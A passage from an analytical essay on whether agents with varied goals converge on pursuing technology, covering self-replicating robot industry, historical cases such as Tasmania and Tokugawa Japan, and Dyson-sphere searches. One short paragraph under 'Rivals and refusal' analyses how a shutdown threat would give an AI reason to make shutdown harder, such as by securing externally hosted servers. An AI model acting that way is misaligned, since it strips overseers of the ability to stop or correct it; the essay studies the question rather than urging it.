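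In the second stage, robots replace the workers and together make everything needed to build more robots. The world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double. To estimate how fast a fully automated industry could double, Davidson and Hadshar compare American manufacturers' output with their physical capital. In 2022, manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Factories that ran day and night under better management might do it in a year or less.

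A second estimate starts from the price of a robot. If a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years because the robots would also need new factories, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers. In their final summary, they give a more cautious estimate, that the first doublings would take on the order of a few years.

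Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with the physicist Damon Binder, gives a similar figure of roughly one doubling a year if labour were free. Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. This improves on looking at manufacturing alone, because mines, power stations and railways would have to double too. But the agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the method behind their first estimate, and the *AI 2027* team, who also give a doubling time of about a year, refer readers to Forethought's work. Someone who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

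The third stage is nanotechnology. Smaller machines can copy themselves faster, as smaller organisms do. Under good conditions, fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, and Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as a rough limit on the doubling time of machines. The comparison is imperfect, though, because rats don't have to make computer chips and they find their food ready-made.

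### How long growth would take

Suppose a self-expanding industry starts with a thousandth of the world's industrial capacity and doubles every year. Ten doublings multiply its capacity by 1,024, so it matches the rest of the world in about ten years. The table gives the time for other rates of growth. The last column assumes that the rest of the world doubles its capacity every 20 years, about as fast as the world economy grows now.

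| Doubling time | Years to match a world that doesn't grow | Years to match a growing world |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 5 | 5.1 |
| 1 year | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 years | 20 | 22 |
| 6 years | 60 | 85 |

The initial size of an agent's industry matters less than its doubling time. If capacity doubles every year, an agent that starts with a thousandth of present world capacity would need about ten years to match the whole. Starting with a hundredth would save only 3.3 years. An agent that had to build everything itself, and so started with a millionth, would need about 20 years. Taking over existing factories would therefore save about ten years, which is a large advantage over a short horizon but a small one over a thousand years.

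Growth could also speed up as the industry gains experience. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from data on other industries that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, and the first doubling in robots took a year, ten doublings would take about 4.4 years. The pattern couldn't continue forever, because infinitely many more doublings would then fit into the next six months. They expect energy to be the limit. By their estimate, a twentieth of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies.

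Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials would run short, because people have always found substitutes or new deposits. But people had decades to find them, because growth was only a few per cent a year. An industry that doubled every year would need a thousand times as many supplies after ten years. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that one kind of equipment might improve more slowly than the rest and limit overall growth.

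A single imported part could have the same effect, as it could for the solar collectors built from Mercury. Suppose every new factory needs a chip that the industry can't make, and outside suppliers provide enough each year for new factories equal to 1% of world capacity. This supply is ten times what the industry needs in its first year, so the industry doubles as planned for four years and reaches 1.6% of world capacity. After that it can add only 1% a year, so it takes about 102 years to match the rest of the world instead of ten. Using half as many chips per factory would cut this to about 53 years. If the suppliers instead increased their output by 10% a year, it would take about 25 years.

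Now suppose the industry spends its first ten years learning to make the chip while it continues to expand with imported ones. When it succeeds, it has 7.6% of world capacity and needs fewer than four more doublings, so the whole process takes less than 14 years. An agent that could buy almost everything would still have a very strong reason to develop the one technology that its suppliers could not provide fast enough.

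### Rivals and refusal

An early start is more valuable when there are rivals. If two industries both double every year and one starts two years earlier, the earlier one stays four times as large as the other until either reaches a limit. If both double every six weeks, a two-year lead makes it about 170,000 times as large. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world in this way. Binder argues that competition would make it hard for anyone to hold back.

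This favours using existing factories at first, but not for everything. Suppose an agent could spend a year designing factories that double every six months instead of every year. If it built nothing in the meantime, it would match the world in six years instead of ten. If the design took more than five years, waiting would be worse than starting with ordinary factories. Building ordinary factories while designing the new ones is better than either, and with a one-year design the agent would match the world in about five and a half years. But it may have to keep its plans secret, since rivals could buy up the same suppliers or persuade them not to sell to it.

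People's threats can influence whether an AI builds new technology or uses what humans have built. A threat to cut off supplies gives the AI a reason to develop its own technology, which would be useful after the cutoff. A credible threat to shut the AI down reduces the value of any long project, as a higher discount rate would, but increases the value of anything that would quickly make shutdown harder, such as servers that someone else agrees to host.

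## Whether human societies with different values converged on technology

Human societies are the only known intelligent agents with differing aims whose technology researchers can compare over thousands of years. They have long had to choose between developing a technology, getting it from neighbours and doing without it. If societies that wanted very different things all ended up with similar tools, that would be some evidence that better technology serves almost any goal.

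### The ideal test

An ideal test would use many societies that started with the same tools and similar land, wanted very different things and had no contact with each other. If a society devoted to prayer, one devoted to conquest and one devoted to leisure all had metal tools several thousand years later, copying could not explain it, and the most likely reason would be that metal tools help with all three goals.

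Societies traded with their neighbours, imitated them and conquered them. If one society invents a plough and 50 others copy it, an observer should count one independent invention, not 51. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s. The copying is still weak evidence that the plough is useful, unless a conqueror forced people to adopt it.

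Human values also overlap far more than the goals Bostrom had in mind. A monastery and an army both need grain, warm clothes and a way to treat fevers. So even if every human society had converged on technology, that would not show whether an agent that cared only about the decimals of pi would do the same.

### Farming and writing

Farming comes closest to an ideal test of convergence. People independently began growing crops in at least half a dozen places, including south-west Asia, China, Mexico, the Andes, New Guinea and eastern North America. They started with different plants, and the peoples of the Americas could not have learned farming from those of Asia.

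However, the timing suggests a shared cause. All of these peoples began within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age, when the climate became warmer and much steadier. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes progress as extremely slow for almost all of the 200,000 years that modern humans had existed, and adds that many foraging societies kept stone-age techniques until they met the modern world. Better tools would presumably have helped people throughout that time. The usefulness claim can therefore be true for a very long time while agents do little to pursue better technology, or try and fail.

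Farming also spread without clearly making people better off. Skeletons from many regions suggest that early farmers were often shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. But farmers could feed more people on the same land, so they came to outnumber their neighbours.

People invented writing at least three times, in Mesopotamia by about 3200 BCE, in China by about 1200 BCE and in Mesoamerica during the first millennium BCE. Most of the earliest Mesopotamian tablets are accounts of goods such as grain and beer. The earliest substantial Chinese texts are questions to ancestors and gods, carved on bone and turtle shell, while many early Mesoamerican inscriptions give dates and the names of rulers. People with different purposes seem to have arrived at the same technology, as Bostrom would predict. But their purposes may have differed less than they appear to, since Chinese officials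 could have kept accounts on bamboo that has rotted away.

The Inca governed about ten million people without writing in the usual sense. They recorded numbers, and perhaps more, on knotted cords called khipus. In Mesoamerica, potters put wheels on small clay animals, but nobody seems to have built carts, probably because there were no oxen or horses to pull them. The effort each technology required and the substitutes available explain both cases better than values do.

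### Inventing the same thing twice

The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, often at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it.

*Convergence*, a chapter of Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010), describes how the psychologist Dean Simonton combined this list with others to collect 1,546 cases of multiple discovery. The numbers of discoveries with two, three or more discoverers fitted a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small chance of success. Kelly sees this as support for inevitability, but the same distribution implies that people miss some discoveries. If each possible discovery has one discoverer on average, 26% have two or more, 37% exactly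 one and 37% none. Multiple discovery could therefore be common even if people missed more than a third of what they could have found in that period.

Kelly's best example comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept nuclear physicists from sharing their work. Six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States worked out the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction, though they wrote it in different ways. Four teams treated it as mere theory. The other two used it in their experiments, and one of them belonged to the project that built the atomic bomb.

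These physicists had studied the same science before the war. Most of the people on Ogburn and Thomas's list likewise lived in Europe or North America during the last few centuries and could read each other's work. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that shared knowledge makes the next step easy to find, but much weaker evidence that societies with different values would look for that step or use it.

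### Regions that the sea divided

Rising seas at the end of the ice age created something closer to an experiment. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) compares regions that had almost no contact between about 10,000 BCE and 1500. He starts from the fact that inventing something costs the same however many people go on to use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, then

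growth rate of technology = g × population

where g is research productivity per person. Better technology feeds more people, who invent more, so a region with more land should pull further and further ahead.

In 1500, four regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had farms and cities, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. If initial population made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. Adding tiny Flinders Island, whose people died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them, lowers the chance to 1 in 120. The table compares population densities with those that Kremer's model predicts.

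| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model fits Australia and Tasmania fairly well but predicts less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. It is also extremely sensitive to land area. By the same formula, an Old World with 1% less land would have had only 1.9 people per square kilometre. Kremer admits that the calculation needs "heroic assumptions".

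The ranking is more convincing than the densities, but five regions are too few to separate the effect of population from other effects of a large area, such as having more species of plants and animals to domesticate. Kremer doesn't consider values. If land or population explains the order, no small region had values so favourable to invention that it overtook a larger one, which modestly supports Bostrom. Yet after 11,500 years apart, some people were crossing oceans with guns while others hunted with wooden spears, so the regions had not reached the same level of technology, though they may have been moving in the same direction.

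### Tools that Tasmanians lost

Tasmania's people did not always move toward more advanced technology. They spent about 10,000 years apart from everyone else, the longest isolation on record according to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more.

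The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that Tasmanians once had some of the missing tools and lost them. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none after about 3,500 years ago. Tasmanians probably also stopped making fitted winter clothing, since they had used some of the bone tools to sew it. Fish bones disappear from the archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, although one archaeologist thinks the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period.

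Henrich explains this pattern with a model in which N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but copies vary, and β measures by how much. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

With more learners, it is more likely that one will, by luck, do better than the person they all copied, and everyone then copies that improvement. Skill therefore grows only if the number of learners, N, is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). The threshold is about 620 people for a skill with α/β = 7 and about 1,700 for a harder one with α/β = 8. Henrich estimates that roughly 800 Tasmanians were available to learn a given skill. That many people could have kept improving the easier skill while slowly losing the harder one, which they might have kept if they had stayed in contact with the mainland.

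Other researchers think the Tasmanians gave up these things because they were not worth the effort. For example, grease may protect skin from cold and wet better than clothing, and seals may have been a better source of food than fish. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego had a similar or harsher climate and hunted similar animals, but used nets, bows and barbed spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. This comparison weakens the climate explanation, but it cannot by itself show that population was the cause.

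The philosopher Krist Vaesen objects in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* that the model relies on strong assumptions about how skills vary among learners and how selectively people learn. Henrich shows that adding some learning from parents slows change without moving the threshold, but he still assumes the other learners can identify the best person to copy. In a later paper with several archaeologists, Vaesen (2016) finds little reason to think population size explains such changes. Comparisons of living and recent societies have also produced conflicting results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that larger Pacific island populations had more kinds of fishing tools, while Mark Collard and colleagues found that environment predicted hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population size did.

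Tasmania's small population or the effort the technologies required could therefore explain the losses, and nobody has shown that Tasmanians' values were unusual. If Henrich is right, people can lose a technology they would all have preferred to keep.

### What predicted the spread of weapons

In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) collected data on 373 societies in 35 small regions around the world, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. For each century, they recorded which of 46 military technologies people in each region used, including kinds of armour, projectiles and fortifications, and combined these into a score. They then looked for what best predicted the score a hundred years later.

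Apart from the earlier score, the clearest predictors were world population, closeness to the Silk Routes across Asia, and the arrival of iron and cavalry. With farm yields added, these explained 72% of the variation, though the effect of yields was small and did not appear in every check. A society's own population, territory and administrative sophistication made no detectable difference. Arabia, for instance, had no large state around 300 CE, but its people adopted much of the Eurasian set of weapons as trade brought them closer to Persia and Rome.

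The regions also came to share particular weapons. Some regions first had ten or more of the technologies in common with another region between 3000 and 2500 BCE, and more reached that level as contact spread outwards from central Eurasia. This is strong evidence of convergence, but mostly among people who could see what their neighbours had.

Turchin and colleagues did not measure values. The closest thing they measured was language. Societies with related languages tended to have similar weapons, perhaps because they had inherited the weapons from a common ancestor or found it easier to learn from each other. The researchers also counted a technology as present whether people had invented it, copied it or received it from an invader. If horsemen conquered a valley and settled there, its score rose even if the original inhabitants' views on horses had not changed.

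World population is hard to interpret as a predictor because it is the same for every region in a given century. It can help explain why scores rose over time but not why one region led another, and any other quantity that rose steadily worldwide might fit just as well. The researchers accept that something they left out could be the real cause.

### Guns, ships and cars

Some societies have restricted or abandoned technologies they already had. The best-known example is Japan, where Portuguese traders introduced guns in 1543. Japanese smiths soon made their own, and gunners helped the warlord Oda Nobunaga win the Battle of Nagashino in 1575. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American essayist Noel Perrin claimed that Japan came to have more guns than any European country, but deliberately went back to the sword under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 until the 1860s. He emphasised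 the values of the samurai, who disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman and treated swords as works of art and marks of rank.

Conrad Totman and other historians of Japan objected that the country never gave up guns. The Tokugawa had won the civil wars, so guns had little military use. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and farmers used large numbers of them to protect crops from boar and deer. The government controlled gunmakers and restricted ownership, partly to keep potential rebels weak. Politics and peace explain most of this, and values played a smaller role. Guns improved little in Japan for two centuries, but after American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate and the lords hurried to get modern ones.

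China's Ming dynasty ended its great voyages for similar reasons. Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions, some of which reached East Africa. The first carried about 27,000 people. The fleets were very expensive and brought back mainly tribute and prestige. Meanwhile, the Mongols threatened the northern border, and civil officials resented the court eunuchs who ran the expeditions. Cost and politics seem enough to explain the decision. Chinese merchants kept sailing to South-East Asia, so the country did not lose its ability to build and use ships.

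A single court could stop the voyages for all of China, whereas Christopher Columbus could go to Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. A technology needs only one ruler's support when many rulers decide separately.

The Amish are a much better example of values shaping which technologies people use. In Old Order Amish communities, mostly in the United States, each church district of a few dozen families agrees on rules for its members by considering what a technology would do to family and community life. Many districts let people ride in a neighbour's car but not own one, because owners might drift away from the community. Some keep a shared telephone in a shed, and many workshops run their tools on compressed air instead of grid electricity.

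The Amish refuse some modern technologies, yet their numbers have grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to around 400,000. They have large families, and most of their children stay. But they buy steel, engines and medical care from outsiders, and they depend on the United States for defence. They also do a good deal of engineering, such as converting electric machines to run on compressed air. Their values have affected which technologies they improve more than whether they improve technology at all.

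### Why progress was uneven

By 1842, British steamships had helped force the Chinese government to accept a humiliating treaty. A few centuries earlier, China had been ahead of Europe in many technologies. Historians disagree about how China lost that lead.

Joel Mokyr gives the most weight to values. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he argues that between 1500 and 1700 educated Europeans came to believe that people could understand nature and use what they learned to improve daily life. They exchanged ideas by letter across the continent, and a thinker who angered one ruler could often move to another's territory. Critics point out that many of the craftsmen who built the new machines had little to do with these scholars. If Mokyr is right, a society could have capable people and still progress slowly because few of them thought research was worthwhile.

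In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), Philip Hoffman treats war as the most important factor and models it as a tournament in which rulers spend on armies to win glory and territory. In his model, weapons improve quickly only if rulers fight often, spend heavily, rely on gunpowder and can easily copy each other's advances. Hoffman thinks western Europe was the only place that met all these conditions for centuries. China, for example, often fought mounted nomads, against whom early guns were less useful.

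Tonio Andrade reaches a related conclusion from Chinese evidence in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016). Chinese armies improved their guns during periods of frequent war, and he thinks they kept up with Europeans in many respects until about 1700. They fell behind during a long peace from the mid-eighteenth century until war with Britain began in 1839. Since Chinese culture did not change suddenly at these dates, this pattern favours rivalry over values as an explanation, at least for weapons.

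War does less to explain steam engines and spinning machines. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), argues that the lower Yangzi region was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. Britain then had the advantages of coal close to its industries and colonies in the Americas. The first steam engines wasted so much fuel that they were worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. American land, much of it worked by enslaved people, supplied cotton that Britain could have replaced with wool only by giving millions of acres to sheep. More recent estimates put England ahead earlier than Pomeranz thought. His point about coal still matters for convergence, because two societies with the same values can make different choices about using steam engines if their fuel prices differ.

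### Selection by competition

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later worked on AI governance, proposed a mechanism that could make societies converge on technology whatever their values. In a 2015 article on technological determinism, he argued that military and economic competition limits which technologies and ways of life can last. A society may reject a powerful weapon or a productive industry for moral reasons, but its rivals can then conquer it, outgrow it or frighten it into reversing that choice.

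Suppose societies that use a new weapon hold a tenth of the land, and that their holdings double each century relative to everyone else's. They will hold 64% of the land after four centuries and 93% after seven. This can happen without anyone changing their values, but only if at least one society adopts the weapon and the weapon gives a large advantage.

Dafoe thinks that people within one society have real choices about technology over a few decades, as the Amish do, but that competition among many societies removes some of those choices over centuries. He can therefore accept much of what historians say about particular decisions and still predict the broad trend. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing. The Ming court's decision shows that advantages may take a long time to matter,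 since just over four centuries passed between Zheng He's last voyage and Britain's defeat of China.

Fear of attack may contribute more to this convergence than conquest does. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology faster when states compete more, because leaders want to avoid attack or coercion. Such leaders pursue technology as a means to survival, much as Bostrom would expect. Where conquest causes the convergence, though, the surviving societies have better technology simply because the others are gone.

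Competition also favours technologies that help a society win, even if its members would prefer a world without them. Two countries may both buy expensive missiles and end up no safer. Like the handloom weavers, their citizens might have good reason to wish nobody had invented the new technology. If a technology spreads through competition, its spread is therefore poor evidence that it serves people's final goals.

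### From societies to AI systems

If several AI systems compete for resources, Dafoe's argument should apply to them fairly directly. Even a system that only wanted to prove theorems would have a reason to match its rivals' defences, and if it didn't, the systems that did would be the ones to survive. The history of weapons gives this prediction reasonable support, although AIs might find it easier than human governments to make agreements that rivals could verify.

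History provides much less evidence about a singleton, which has no arms race to keep up with. The closest human parallels are Tokugawa Japan and China during its long peace, and both let their weapons fall behind. Other technology still advanced in both countries. Japanese farmers, for example, adopted better tools and fertilisers and raised more silk. But those farmers wanted higher incomes and competed for customers, even if their rulers had no serious rivals, and a singleton might contain no one like them.

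Human rulers are also a poor model for a singleton with very large goals. They lived for a few decades, worried about rebellion and had little idea what organised research could achieve. A superintelligence with the goal of filling galaxies with paperclips would gain much more from better technology than a shogun who wanted to keep his family in power. The case for expecting it to do research therefore has to rest mostly on its goals and the stopping rules rather than on history.

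Population size may also affect an AI's technological progress, but in a different way. Kremer's model depends on many minds, which an AI could make by copying itself. In Henrich's terms, exact copies would have an α of zero and would not forget how to make a tool, as the Tasmanians may have done. But if the copies also thought alike, β would be close to zero, and a million of them might make no more lucky mistakes than one. They would have to improve their technology on purpose or differ enough to try different things.

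Competition could still influence a singleton that had emerged from it. The winner of a long technological race would probably start with advanced technology and large research facilities, so further progress would take fewer resources. Its developers might also have trained it during the race to value progress for its own sake, in which case it would continue its research even without rivals. An agent that had wanted technology only to win would have lost its main reason to continue.

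## What the absence of visible alien engineering shows

Human history covers one species over a few thousand years. Our galaxy is about ten billion years old, so another civilisation, or the machines that replaced it, could have spent millions of years improving its technology. If such agents usually collect energy on a large scale, astronomers might be able to see the results. Astronomers have searched for signs of this but have not confirmed any so far.

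### From Dyson to Tipler

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed searching for alien engineering in 1960. He expected a growing civilisation to want more and more energy until it surrounded its star with collectors, which would give off heat that telescopes could detect.

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that humanity is alone in the Milky Way, because any earlier civilisation would have had time to reach Earth. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) estimates that spreading through the galaxy would take one million to 100 million years, at most about 1% of the galaxy's age. Hart added that any explanation for the absence of aliens based on what they want, such as a lack of interest in travel, would have to hold for every civilisation throughout its history.

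In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler considered a civilisation that sends out von Neumann probes, which build copies of themselves, instead of travellers. He thought it could explore the galaxy within 300 million years and would have to pay for very few of the probes. Nobody has found such a probe in our solar system, and he concluded from their absence that no such civilisation exists.

Tipler's premise is close to Bostrom's claim that agents with almost any goal would have reason to launch a probe. But someone confident that civilisations are common could accept the same evidence and reject the premise instead, concluding that capable agents usually don't launch probes. Which conclusion is better depends on how common civilisations are.

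### Why a Dyson sphere would glow

Machines that run on starlight turn nearly all of it into heat. Unless a Dyson sphere gives off energy as fast as it takes it in, it keeps getting hotter. If all of a star's power L leaves through the outside of a sphere of radius R, the sphere settles at a temperature of

T = (L/(4πσR²))^(1/4)

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. For a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance, this is about 394 kelvin. An object that warm shines most brightly at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres, in the infrared, whereas sunlight is brightest at about 0.5.

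A partial sphere covering half the star would block half its visible light and re-emit that energy as infrared. Dust around a star has much the same effect, so every search has to distinguish possible engineering from dust.

### A hundred thousand galaxies

If Hart was right, a civilisation able to enclose one star should soon fill its galaxy. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, add that interstellar travel looks much easier than building a Dyson sphere. Humanity's solar panels fall short of enclosing the Sun by a factor of about 10¹⁷, while its most distant probes fall short of the nearest star by a factor of only a few thousand. (Settling another star is harder than flying past it, of course.)

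They therefore looked for whole galaxies full of collectors, using images from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the sky at four infrared wavelengths in 2010. About 100,000 galaxies were close and large enough that they would have been included in the sample if they had been bright at 12 micrometres. The only earlier published search of this kind, by James Annis in 1999, covered 163 galaxies.

Griffith and colleagues modelled each galaxy as old stars plus alien waste heat, and calculated what share of the starlight the waste heat could represent. No galaxy exceeded 85%. Fifty exceeded 50%. The researchers had not rigorously checked these fifty, but they are probably galaxies in which dust absorbs the light of many young stars. The model counts heat from such dust as alien waste heat, so its results are upper limits. These limits apply only to energy that leaves at wavelengths WISE could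 detect.

They also checked 1,732 sources from surveys of hydrogen gas, which include galaxies with almost no visible stars. A galaxy with every star enclosed might look like that, but it should also be bright in the infrared. None of the sources was both dark in visible light and bright in the infrared.

If a share f of all galaxies had civilisations using more than 85% of the starlight, the chance of finding none among 100,000 would be about e^(−100,000f), which falls below 5% once f exceeds three in 100,000. Such galaxies must therefore be rare, at least in our part of the universe. The survey puts a much weaker limit on galaxies where a civilisation uses a tenth of the light.

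### Seven unusual stars

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched for partial Dyson spheres around individual stars within 300 parsecs (about 1,000 light years). They combined visible-light measurements from the Gaia spacecraft with infrared data from WISE and a ground-based survey. They calculated how ordinary stars would look with collectors at 100 to 700 kelvin blocking at least a tenth of their light, and kept the stars that closely matched one of the resulting 220,745 models. The table shows how many stars remained after each stage.

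| Stage | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Stars within 300 parsecs | About 5 million |
| Detected by WISE at 12 and 22 micrometres | About 320,000 |
| Close match to a Dyson sphere model | 11,243 |
| Not in a dusty cloud, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, a companion star or other problems | 5,137 |
| Clear signal at both wavelengths | 368 |
| Passed inspection of the images by eye | 7 |

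The researchers rejected 328 of the last 368 stars because their images overlapped with other sources. The seven stars they did not reject, labelled A to G, were all red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Their infrared light would fit collectors covering 3% to 16% of each star.

In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024) found radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. They proposed that the infrared light came from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. Such a galaxy can be faint in visible light but bright at the two longest WISE wavelengths, where the telescope blurs together anything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

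*High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025) used sharper radio images and found that the source near G was the active centre of a galaxy, more than five arcseconds from the star. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) also compared the stars' positions with the centres of the infrared light, and found them about three arcseconds apart for candidates B and C.

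The James Webb Space Telescope observed candidates D and E in 2025. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports that each star has a galaxy about one arcsecond away in the sky but billions of light years behind it. At 15 micrometres, candidate D's star supplied only about 2% of the light. A Dyson sphere that matched the earlier data would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so its light would have appeared to come from the star.

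| Candidate | Evidence for a background galaxy by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A | Suggestive: a radio source almost exactly in line with the star |
| B | Strong: a radio source at the centre of the infrared light |
| C | Strong: a faint, probable galaxy at the centre of the infrared light |
| D | Confirmed by the Webb telescope |
| E | Confirmed by the Webb telescope |
| F | Ambiguous |
| G | Confirmed by radio images |

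Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the stars are ordinary, mature red dwarfs, and added three similar cases, H, I and J, which remain unresolved. The older data contained almost no sign of a galaxy behind D, but the Webb telescope found one, so the lack of clear evidence about F or I is little reason to infer a Dyson sphere.

Suazo and colleagues expected background galaxies to explain only a few of their candidates. They estimated a one in 80,000 chance that a suitable galaxy would lie within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star, and applied it only to stars that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE detected some of those stars at these wavelengths because a galaxy behind them supplied the infrared. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments, though other checks would have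 removed many of them.

An earlier Hephaistos study of more than 100 million stars found that, in the most favourable case, at most about one star in 100,000 could have a partial Dyson sphere. That limit would still allow up to about a million partial Dyson spheres in a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

The searches are also much better at detecting large energy use than good technology. If human energy use grew a trillionfold, it would reach about 5% of the Sun's output. That is still less than the smallest share of a star's light captured in the models that Suazo and colleagues used for their first selection. A civilisation could have atomically precise factories, nearly perfect computers and a cure for every disease without appearing in any of these surveys.

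### Few civilisations or quiet ones

Let λ be the average number of civilisations that a search could expect within its range, counting only those whose light has had time to arrive. Let q be the share that build something the search would detect. If each civilisation arises and decides independently, the number of visible builders follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λq, and the chance of seeing none is

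e^(−λq)

| Share that build visibly, q | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 61% | Practically nil |
| 90% | 99.1% | 41% | Practically nil |

Silence therefore limits the product of λ and q. If astronomers knew that λ was 100, they could conclude that q was probably below 3%, which would be strong evidence against the idea that capable agents generally expand. But if they knew that λ was 0.01, they would learn almost nothing about q, because an empty sky would be likely even if every civilisation built as much as it could.

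Nobody knows λ. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.01 or 100, and q is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of λ. An observer who sees an empty sky should then conclude that civilisations are almost certainly rare, because the chance that λ is 100 falls from 50% to about one in 44,000. The observer learns almost nothing about what civilisations do, since the chance that q is 90% only falls from 50% to 49.8%.

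Multiplying single best guesses to estimate λ, the expected number of alien civilisations, hides how likely it is that there are none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that λ is 1,000 and a 90% chance that it is 0.001. The average is about 100, but the chance of an empty sky is about 90%, even if every civilisation builds visibly. The real uncertainty about λ is wider than in this example. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that once scientists take this uncertainty into account, it is not at all unlikely that humanity is alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe.

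The formula also assumes that civilisations decide independently. If they all face the same physics, they may all reach the same decision. For example, there may be a better source of energy than starlight that every advanced civilisation finds. One such fact could make q close to zero everywhere, which partly answers Hart's objection that an explanation has to cover every civilisation. Someone who gave such a fact a 50% chance beforehand should not be astonished to see no alien engineering, however large λ is.

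### Expanders that nobody sees coming

Observers might see little expansion even if it is common. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) models "grabby" civilisations. Each expands from its origin at a fixed speed, visibly changes the space it occupies and stops when it meets another. No new civilisation can arise inside that space, so observers like us arise in places that no expander has reached yet, whether or not most of the universe is already full.

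Hanson and colleagues built the model to explain why humans appeared so early. If intelligent life requires six very improbable steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all grows roughly with the sixth power of time, so a planet ten times as old would be a million times as likely to have done so. Some stars will last for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear much later than humans, unless expanding civilisations fill the universe first and prevent later ones from arising. This reasoning is weaker if planets around long-lived stars are poorly suited to life, because humans would then not be especially early.

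The faster the expanders travel, the less warning observers get. If the expanders start at a distance D and travel at a speed v, their light arrives after D/c years and they arrive after D/v years, where c is the speed of light. The table gives the time between the two arrivals for a start one billion light years away. It also gives the fraction of the space reached by their light that they have not yet occupied, which is 1 − (v/c)³. Both calculations leave out the expansion of the universe.

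| Speed of expansion | Warning time | Share of space with a view of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1 billion years | 87.5% |
| 90% | 111 million years | 27% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 3% |

The absence of visible alien engineering is therefore weak evidence against very fast expanders and much stronger evidence against slow ones. The simple calculation with λ and q does not capture this difference because it treats observers as equally likely to exist regardless of where the expanders are.

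Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby (expanding) civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. But they infer the civilisations' high expansion speed partly from the fact that nobody has seen them, so the empty sky isn't independent evidence for the model. Their result does support the claim that if quiet civilisations often become grabby, quiet ones must be rare too, because otherwise the expanders they produced would already be everywhere. Someone who believes more strongly that capable agents expand should therefore expect humanity to have fewer neighbours.

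### Cold or hidden machines

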